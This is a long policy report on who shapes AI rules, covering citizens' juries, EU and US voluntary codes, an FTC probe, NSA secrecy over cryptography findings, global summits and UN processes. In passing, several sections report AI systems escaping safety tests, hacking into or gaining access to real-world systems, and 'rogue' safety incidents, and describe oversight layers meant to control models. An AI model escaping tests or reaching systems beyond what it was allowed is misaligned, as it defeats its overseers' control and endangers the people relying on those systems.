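In early 2024 Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet. Belgium invited 60 randomly selected people to spend three weekends between February and April working out how Europe should handle AI. They heard from experts, discussed the subject in small groups and wrote recommendations.

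The timing was much worse, because EU negotiators had settled the content of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The panel's report could only inform a general debate about the EU's next priorities, and no institution had promised to respond to it. It is hard to find a decision that the panel changed.

A smaller British exercise had more effect. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. It worked with health researchers to commission two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. Each jury spent five days considering four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors to patients, recruiting staff, and deciding whether an offender should enter a rehabilitation programme. The organisers asked jurors whether they would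 accept a less accurate system if its decisions could be explained.

In the two medical cases, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice, they cared at least as much about explanations, partly because a rejected applicant can use one to challenge the decision or do better next time. The guidance, published in 2020, told organisations to fit their explanations to the context. Discussions with industry had supported the same approach, so the juries were probably not the only cause, but they answered a question that a regulator was still trying to settle. A government that wants a national assembly to matter should schedule it before the main negotiations and commit in advance to replying in writing.

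### Laws that make companies consult

No government can hold an assembly on every hiring tool or fraud detector, so some laws require companies to do the consulting. Kaminski and Malgieri trace these duties to two movements with different aims. Campaigners for racial justice wanted communities to control the technologies that police used on them. Regulators were asking companies to manage their own risks, and consulting people is one way to find those risks. The resulting laws often use the campaigners' vocabulary but let companies decide whether and how to consult.

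The EU's data protection law requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data and to ask for the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". It also lets them protect commercial interests while doing so. California's draft rules of November 2024 were weaker. They said a company's risk assessment "may involve" outside parties, such as consumers or advocacy groups, so a company that involved nobody would have complied. Colorado required a state task force on facial recognition to include representatives of affected groups. Compliance with that requirement is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a seat is empty, while it takes a court case to establish whether consultation was "appropriate".

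The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required many organisations that use high-risk AI to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected when assessing its impact on fundamental rights. Negotiations reduced this duty to a suggestion, in the final law's non-binding preamble, that organisations "could" involve them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work, but this does not give workers a say. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has also revised the timetable for several of the duties on high-risk systems.

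German works councils, which employees elect, have much more power. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor staff, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. This duty works because it names the party to involve, applies before the system is introduced, requires the employer to pay for expertise and has a consequence if the employer ignores it. Kaminski and Malgieri likewise want legislators to strengthen these duties and give affected groups the resources to use them. The German model is difficult to copy for people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. Rejected loan applicants, for example, have no shared workplace in which to elect representatives. A legislator could name existing organisations, such as consumer associations,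 to act for them.

### The same five questions for two processes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence both contain voluntary commitments for frontier developers to manage serious risks. The two documents were written through very different processes.

| Question | EU code of practice (2024–25) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
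| Who was invited? | Companies, researchers, authors' groups and civil society, by open application | The president and six companies |
| Who drafted it? | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | The White House and companies have apparently not said |
| Who saw the drafts? | Every participant, and the public | Apparently only those involved in the talks |
| What changed? | The list of compulsory risks and the copyright rules, among others | Unknown for the text; the companies added deadlines two months later |
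| Who could refuse? | Companies could decline to sign; the Commission could reject the code | The president and each company |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models but describes many of them in broad terms. The EU's code of practice turns these into specific steps on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

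The Commission opened the process to anyone with a relevant interest or expertise and held the first full meeting online on September 30, 2024. Participants joined four working groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and released the final version on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

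In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Juha Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser on AI, says that more than 1,000 stakeholders took part and calls their participation "very important". That number doesn't show how much influence they had. Few people can speak at length in a process that large, so influence depends heavily on who gets a smaller meeting.

Companies that build the models attended separate, smaller workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies a structural advantage. They wrote that other participants had to rely largely on written comments and on big online meetings where they could vote for questions in an app. The AI Act had made this unequal access likely, because it lets the Commission invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a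 code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process".

There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, because only a developer knows whether its engineers can run a proposed test in a week or need six months. But a developer also has an interest in exaggerating the time a test would take, and outsiders who don't attend can't question the estimate. Publishing minutes and letting a few outside evaluators attend would have kept most of the benefit.

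The treatment of discrimination is the clearest change between drafts. In the early drafts, large-scale discrimination was among the systemic risks that every signatory with a very powerful model had to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list, together with other risks to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, as did civil society groups. The final code kept four compulsory risks:

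- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

It also obliged signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The protesters therefore recovered part of what they had lost. They managed this because they could compare the published draft with the previous one, and because they had allies in parliament who knew what the law was supposed to mean. Nobody outside the process can be certain who persuaded the chairs to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional.

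Authors and other copyright owners did worse. They commented at every stage, but in July 2025 about 40 of their organisations declared that the code failed to protect them and that its drafters had largely ignored their feedback. Some disappointment was unavoidable, since developers wanted looser copyright rules and authors wanted tighter ones. But developers had more leverage because they could refuse to sign, which would have made the code look like a failure. An authors' group could only leave, and the process would have continued without it.

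By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Companies had some bargaining power throughout the drafting because they could refuse to sign, but the law limited that power by allowing the Commission to impose common rules if the code failed.

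### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, so American officials had no such fallback when they negotiated with the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the Accord at the White House. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump then posted the text, which fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

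1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
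4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duty now, but it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier, told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

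The companies agreed to their first deadlines on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, they are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

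The deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But a company could meet all of them with an auditor it chose, standards it wrote and a report that nobody outside the company reads. Because the auditor is hired a month before the standards are due, it could also be checking the company on January 31 against rules the company had just finished. The task force could strengthen the pact with little extra effort by asking the companies to publish the auditor's name, terms and main findings.

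### The FTC probe of the signatories

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law and had quietly opened an inquiry into AI companies several weeks before the signing. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended the ceremony and announced the inquiry the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relationship with the same companies, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026).

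In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents. The probe followed scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not disclosed earlier, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively". On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

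Unlike the Accord, a subpoena can compel a company to respond, because a company that ignores it can end up in court. The FTC could use one to learn what happened inside a company during an incident, even if the company hadn't invited it to investigate. But consumer protection law mainly covers deceptive and unfair treatment of customers, so it applies more readily to false promises about safety than to dangers facing people who aren't customers.

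Ferguson's roles at the FTC and on the task force create a problem for everyone involved. A company under investigation may agree to things at a task force meeting because it fears the FTC, and may hope that pleasing the task force will bring a gentler investigation. Austin suspects that the administration is saving enforcement for use if the companies coordinate in a way it dislikes, such as by slowing down. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Appointing an investigator with no seat on the task force would remove the suspicion with almost no downside.

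### Was the public missing, and did it matter?

Austin mainly objects that a few executives and officials made these decisions in private, although most people wanted something else. In polls Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Such polls record quick answers to short questions, so officials can't use them to decide which tests to require. But they do suggest that the public would have asked for more than a voluntary pact, and no one involved in the decisions had the job of asking for it.

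The defence of using a small group is that it can act fast. The signing came only 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and the first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. The EU needed more than nine months to write its code, even with the AI Act already in force. Rules that arrive next summer are of limited use if models are escaping from test environments this summer. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a related case at the signing for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

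The Accord was drafted quickly partly because it postpones the slow work. The EU's drafters spent most of their time deciding which risks companies must test for and what counts as adequate evidence. The Accord leaves those questions to each company. Still, a short pact that makes six companies appoint someone responsible for safety is better than having nothing for nine months.

A government could sign a short emergency pact with AI companies, publish it the same day, and make it expire after a year unless an open process has confirmed or replaced it. The urgent measures would start at once, and smaller developers, safety researchers and consumer groups could still influence the detailed standards. Without an expiry date, temporary rules that suit the companies may become permanent because nobody has a reason to reopen them.

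### How much of the process companies control

Capture occurs when the parties a rule is meant to restrain control how officials write or apply it. The easiest evidence to collect is about who has access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, while negotiators were finishing the AI Act. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12, and academics and research institutes one.

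Spending is similarly unbalanced. The same group estimated in 2025 that technology companies and their associations spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier. In Washington, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that total covers many subjects besides AI.

Written comments look more balanced when individuals and organisations are counted together than when they are counted separately. In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how to hold AI systems accountable and received more than 1,400 comments, most of them from individuals. Of the roughly 175 organisations that replied, about 48% were companies or trade associations, 37% were non-profit advocates, and 15% were research bodies. The mix of organisations probably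 matters more than the total number of comments, because detailed comments from organisations are usually more useful to officials revising a clause.

These figures do not prove that companies got what they wanted. Officials have good reasons to meet the firms they plan to regulate, and technology companies far outnumber digital rights charities. Companies also disagree with each other. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law for frontier developers, while several industry groups opposed it.

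There is less evidence about how outside parties affect the final rules. In 2006, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on forty rules from four US agencies. They found that businesses sent more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. None of the rules concerned AI, but US agencies still use the same procedure. On AI, *Time* magazine obtained a document in which OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk. The final AI Act did not automatically classify them as high-risk, though legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models. Other companies and some governments had made the same argument, so OpenAI was at most one cause among several.

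Companies can also influence AI policy without meeting officials to lobby them. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry shapes it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider at all, and ten mentioned influence through academic research, for example by funding it. Because these are experts' opinions, they can't establish how often either kind of influence occurs. But agenda-setting is plausible, because officials who learn about AI mainly from developers are likely to share developers' concerns.

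The most convincing sign of capture is an unexplained change in a rule's text that matches one party's private request. Outsiders can look for such changes if the government publishes successive drafts, the comments on each and a log of meetings. Only people with time to read these records can use them, so outsiders also need funding. California's utilities commission makes electricity and gas companies pay the reasonable costs of consumer groups whose evidence made a substantial contribution to a decision, and the companies don't choose which groups get paid. An AI regulator could finance outside experts the same way.

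### When secrecy is justified

In December 2026 a dispute over cryptography showed how hard it can be to decide what to make public. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Publishing the details could help criminals and foreign spies, but keeping them secret leaves banks, hospitals and other governments relying on protection that a few people know is weaker than it looks.

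The companies had been discussing this privately with the Trump administration since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, that they were progressing much faster than expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. According to a *New York Times* account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

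On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the agency was disputing the reports about a pause.

In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies support moving to new methods, which don't share the weaknesses, and describe no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they defend testing models for these abilities before release, because early discovery gives defenders time.

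Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, takes a similar position. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that confidence in a code comes from years of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

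The parties broadly agree that some details should stay secret for a while, but disagree about whether the research should continue. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if rivals are only months behind, because a pause would then delay defenders and gain them little. If the work needs enormous computing power that few organisations have, a pause could delay everyone, and there would be less for a spy to steal. Only insiders know which is closer to the truth, and all of them have interests of their own. The NSA benefits from knowing about weaknesses in other countries' codes, and the companies want to keep working.

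How much to publish also depends on what a weakness affects. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked only on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details let other cryptographers check the work at little risk. The findings behind December's warning are different because they concern mathematics that people still depend on.

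Secrecy does harm even when no one has broken a code yet. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later, so a hospital that switches encryption a year late may expose a year of patient records. The companies knew enough to bring their own migration forward to the first half of 2027, but other organisations got their first official warning in December.

An earlier dispute over cryptography suggests how governments could include outsiders without publishing everything. Around 1980 the NSA feared that academic papers on cryptography would help foreign governments. In 1981 a study group of university representatives and an NSA official recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency for review before publication. Researchers remained free to publish even if the agency objected. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented from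 the recommendation. A similar panel today could include independent cryptographers, a representative of the banks and hospitals that must replace their systems, and a representative of allied governments. They would see the findings under strict security and advise whether to pause research, whom to warn and when to publish. The government would announce the panel's members and a date for reviewing whether the findings should stay secret.

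The NSA's role seems to go beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei thinks the cooperation on encryption was sensible, and the people involved may well have made good decisions. But developers can't tell whether officials treated their rivals more gently, and people whom a model might harm can't object to standards they haven't seen. Publishing the criteria, the number of models reviewed and the number held back would not help an attacker.

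## Coordinating across countries

Most of the people an American AI model might harm live outside the United States. They have no vote in American elections, and they cannot object to standards that American officials apply in secret. Even if their own governments consult them thoroughly, those governments may have little power over the companies that build the models.

### Why national inclusion is not enough

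Suppose Kenya's government runs an excellent public consultation on voice cloning, then bans software that imitates real people without their consent. A fraudster abroad can still download an open model from a foreign company, copy a Nairobi man's voice and phone his mother for money. The Kenyans who helped write the ban had a real say in it, but Kenya will struggle to enforce it against either the fraudster or the company.

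The United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15%, according to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so, and many depend on American models. After the US government put a hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 in summer 2026, many countries in a US-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

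States hesitate to be careful alone for much the same reason as rival companies do. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because of worries that European firms were falling behind. Nobody can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine a company that skips its safety tests, so states have to agree on rules voluntarily. They have tried three ways of doing so.

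| Design | Governments in the room | Companies | Civil society and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small clubs of capable states | Usually about 7 to 10 | By invitation, sometimes as signatories | Rarely |
| AI summits | 28 at the first, more than 90 signatories at the fourth | Chief executives, often on the main stage | Few at first, many later, mostly at separate sessions |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 members may attend | May attend and send submissions | May attend and send submissions |

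### Small clubs

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, started the Hiroshima Process in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI and later a system for companies to report on how they follow it. Like-minded governments can be quick both to agree on such measures and to lose interest in them. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, did not mention the process. The leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure there at a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the wider discussions.

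On November 9, 2026, a different group met in Paris. Nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so that countries can compare them. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

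The commitment on internal use is valuable because many checks on AI companies apply only at release. Two leading American developers also signed, although their government did not. But Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing, and the declaration has no deadlines or penalties. On several points it commits "policy makers, researchers and developers", but only heads of government and chief executives signed it, and nobody signed for researchers or the people the models affect.

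### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including both the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Only about a hundred people attended, few of them from civil society. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's main trade union federation, told the prime minister in a letter that the event shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI.

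Civil society's role grew over the next three summits. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each host tried something different.

| Summit | Civil society's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A few invited guests | Declaration on catastrophic risks, signed by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Still small | Voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
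| Paris, February 2025 | Seats on a steering committee and in working groups, but limited access to the main summit | Statement on inclusive AI, signed by about 60 countries but not by the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Working groups, accredited events before the summit and sessions on the main programme | Declaration signed by more than 90 countries, including the United States and China |

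The New Delhi summit was also open to the general public. One side event brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. But the organisers excluded civil society on the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the hosts granted civil society its space at the summit without negotiation. They found little connection between civil society's sessions and decisions on the main agenda. The final declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments, and it does not address human rights, which many of these groups had made their priority.

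This evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer, since they work for organisations that campaign for a larger role and helped to run the 400-person event. They also do not trace particular proposals through successive drafts, as outsiders could with the EU code of practice. Still, the exclusion from the hall is easy to verify, and they credit researchers and campaigners with helping to get equity, national sovereignty and access to AI onto the agenda. It seems that outside groups could influence the summits' agenda, but not what governments agreed to do.

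The summits have no permanent secretariat, which is part of the problem. Each host chooses its own agenda and how to consult people, so a charity that learned how to influence the Paris summit had to start again in New Delhi. A company with a large policy staff can adapt more easily. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could help by publishing the agenda early, taking comments on a draft declaration and reporting on what happened to the promises made in New Delhi.

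### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN separates scientific assessment of AI from political discussion. A scientific panel reviews what researchers know about AI, and governments and other parties then discuss its findings at a yearly Global Dialogue. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, set up both by consensus in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. No more than two members may come from the same country, so the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power, can together hold at most four seats. When the General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, 117 countries approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

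The members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. They also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept the same facts, but somebody else has to propose the rules.

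The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months taking input through regional meetings, online consultations and a questionnaire that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The questionnaire asked people to choose up to four priorities, say what would make the Dialogue a success, and name the voices missing from global discussions. PNAI (2026), a policy network attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, answered the last question with a long list, including local regulators, informal workers and people who don't speak English. It added that a lack of money, translation and technical knowledge often makes their participation "consultative rather than influential".

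Estimates of attendance vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. On either count, far more governments took part than at any of the summits. Civil society also had more direct access to governments than it had in New Delhi. A speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote in the session for senior government representatives and asked them to build on existing internet forums before creating new ones (APC, 2026).

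A keynote does not allow for discussion, however. Five civil society coalitions reported afterwards that they had few chances to talk with governments directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. Their joint review, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), recommends practical changes that would cost little, such as help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Someone from Malawi who gets a visa late or learns too late about a speaking slot is in effect left out, even if the event is open to all.

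The Dialogue produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on September 8. Governments did not negotiate it. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging on four points:

- AI could do a great deal of good, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
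- Everyone must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Most governments could accept all four points without changing anything they do.

### What poorer countries asked for

In the consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership, called at the Dialogue for investment in computing power, data, skills and public institutions. They wanted to be able to develop and govern AI, which requires more than access to a chatbot built by others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported guaranteed access for developing countries.

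These priorities conflict less than they seem to. A health ministry that can't test a diagnostic model also can't enforce a safety rule on it, so funding testing would serve both aims. Funding data centres might not serve both, since it would mostly increase the amount of AI in use.

Human rights were more divisive. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's. The post concludes that access to technology, and the ability to set conditions on that access, is the theme most likely to lead to real commitments at the UN.

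A government's priorities may also differ from those of its people. A minister can want a data centre that people in neighbouring villages don't want, and a government that spies on journalists has reason to leave human rights out of the discussion. Giving each country a seat therefore only partly includes the people who live there.

### Who should set the rules?

On September 22, 2026, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint call for control of frontier models. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports, they cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining access to real-world systems. They made three demands:

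1. Companies should submit every frontier model to mandatory testing before launch, and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

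The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questions whether global rules can work without the two leading AI powers. Their absence is a serious problem for the third demand, because an international body could not inspect an American laboratory without American consent. It matters less for the first demand, because the EU, Canada and Australia could each make testing a condition of selling a model to their citizens, and few developers would want to give up all of those markets. But the signatories called for testing without promising to pass such laws.

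The US government opposes letting an international body set the rules for AI. In September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the US rejected any "centralized control and global governance of AI". The US sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. A year after Kratsios spoke, President Trump promoted AI to the General Assembly while other leaders asked for safeguards, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The administration prefers partnerships that it leads. The main one, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At Pax Silica's second meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

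China's government says it wants every country to have a voice, and presents itself as a partner that will help others build their own AI. It took part in the UN Dialogue and voted for the scientific panel. It is also creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. At a private discussion among AI policy specialists later that month, some said the organisation was for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. Tanner and colleagues don't name the speakers in their summary of the discussion, and American and European think tanks organised the forum, so a Chinese or Kazakh participant might have judged the organisation more kindly. But the speakers thought China had helped poorer countries in a more practical way by releasing open models.

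Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered outsiders any power over its own developers. The United States leaves the rules to its own officials and companies, while China gives other countries a seat in an organisation that so far has no authority over Chinese laboratories. The EU wants the UN to have a central role in setting standards. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the General Assembly that the industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

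### Companies at the table

Company executives now take part in most of these meetings. Besides attending the lunch at the G7, they sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which a UN agency launched in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Nigeria, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

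As with national rules, companies know most about what current models can do and which tests work, but a company that helps write a rule can weaken it. In international talks, a developer's promise may be the best commitment available when its own government won't sign an agreement. But a president who needs investment may not want to argue with an executive who is taking part in the talks.

The September call, which only governments and the Commission signed, demanded mandatory testing before release and raised the possibility of an international body to verify compliance. In the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the proposed body was reduced to a plan to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both. Companies may have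 softened the text, but France, Britain and Japan, which had not signed the September call, had also joined. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell who asked for the changes.

Some companies see benefits in strict rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) surveyed 32 private-sector actors, and the most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would benefit both their organisations and the public. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent the private sector. They recommend defining each company's role in advance, requiring reports that outsiders can check, and building accountability into the process. For example, a company's engineers could explain to negotiators how a test for bioweapons knowledge works, then leave the room while governments decide what score is too dangerous. The organisers would publish the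 engineers' explanation, except for dangerous details, so that independent scientists could correct it.

Groups outside the companies often weaken their influence by working separately. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters published between July and October 2026. One came from 1,386 employees of frontier developers, two from supporters of independent evaluation, and one from 84 academics, experts and organisations, mostly in developing countries. All four called for independent oversight, but their organisers had worked separately and few people signed more than one. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped to produce one of the letters, regards this as a failure of coordination. A joint letter would have lost some detail but been harder for a negotiator to ignore.

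### A citizens' track

Some researchers and charities want citizens to contribute directly to international talks on AI through a "citizens' track", since governments, companies and campaign groups all claim to speak for the public. In the version Davies describes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, local groups would hold community assemblies on AI using shared materials, and citizens of many countries would also deliberate together. The results would enter official talks through "docking points", places in the process where negotiators have to hear and consider them. A docking point at the next Dialogue might be an hour in the main session, followed by a written reply from the co-chairs.

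The supporters have collected evidence that people can handle AI as a subject. Their case book covers more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). That is an average of about 2,500 people per exercise, far too many for a typical citizens' assembly, so a few large exercises probably account for most of the total. The campaign was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026. Switzerland's foreign ministry has helped fund the work, which is encouraging because Switzerland will host the next summit.

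No full-scale global citizens' assembly on AI appears to have met yet, but organisers have run two on other subjects:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The climate and ecological crisis | Food systems and climate change |
| Members | 100 | 105, from 60 countries and territories |
| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours, in 14 online sessions over seven weeks |
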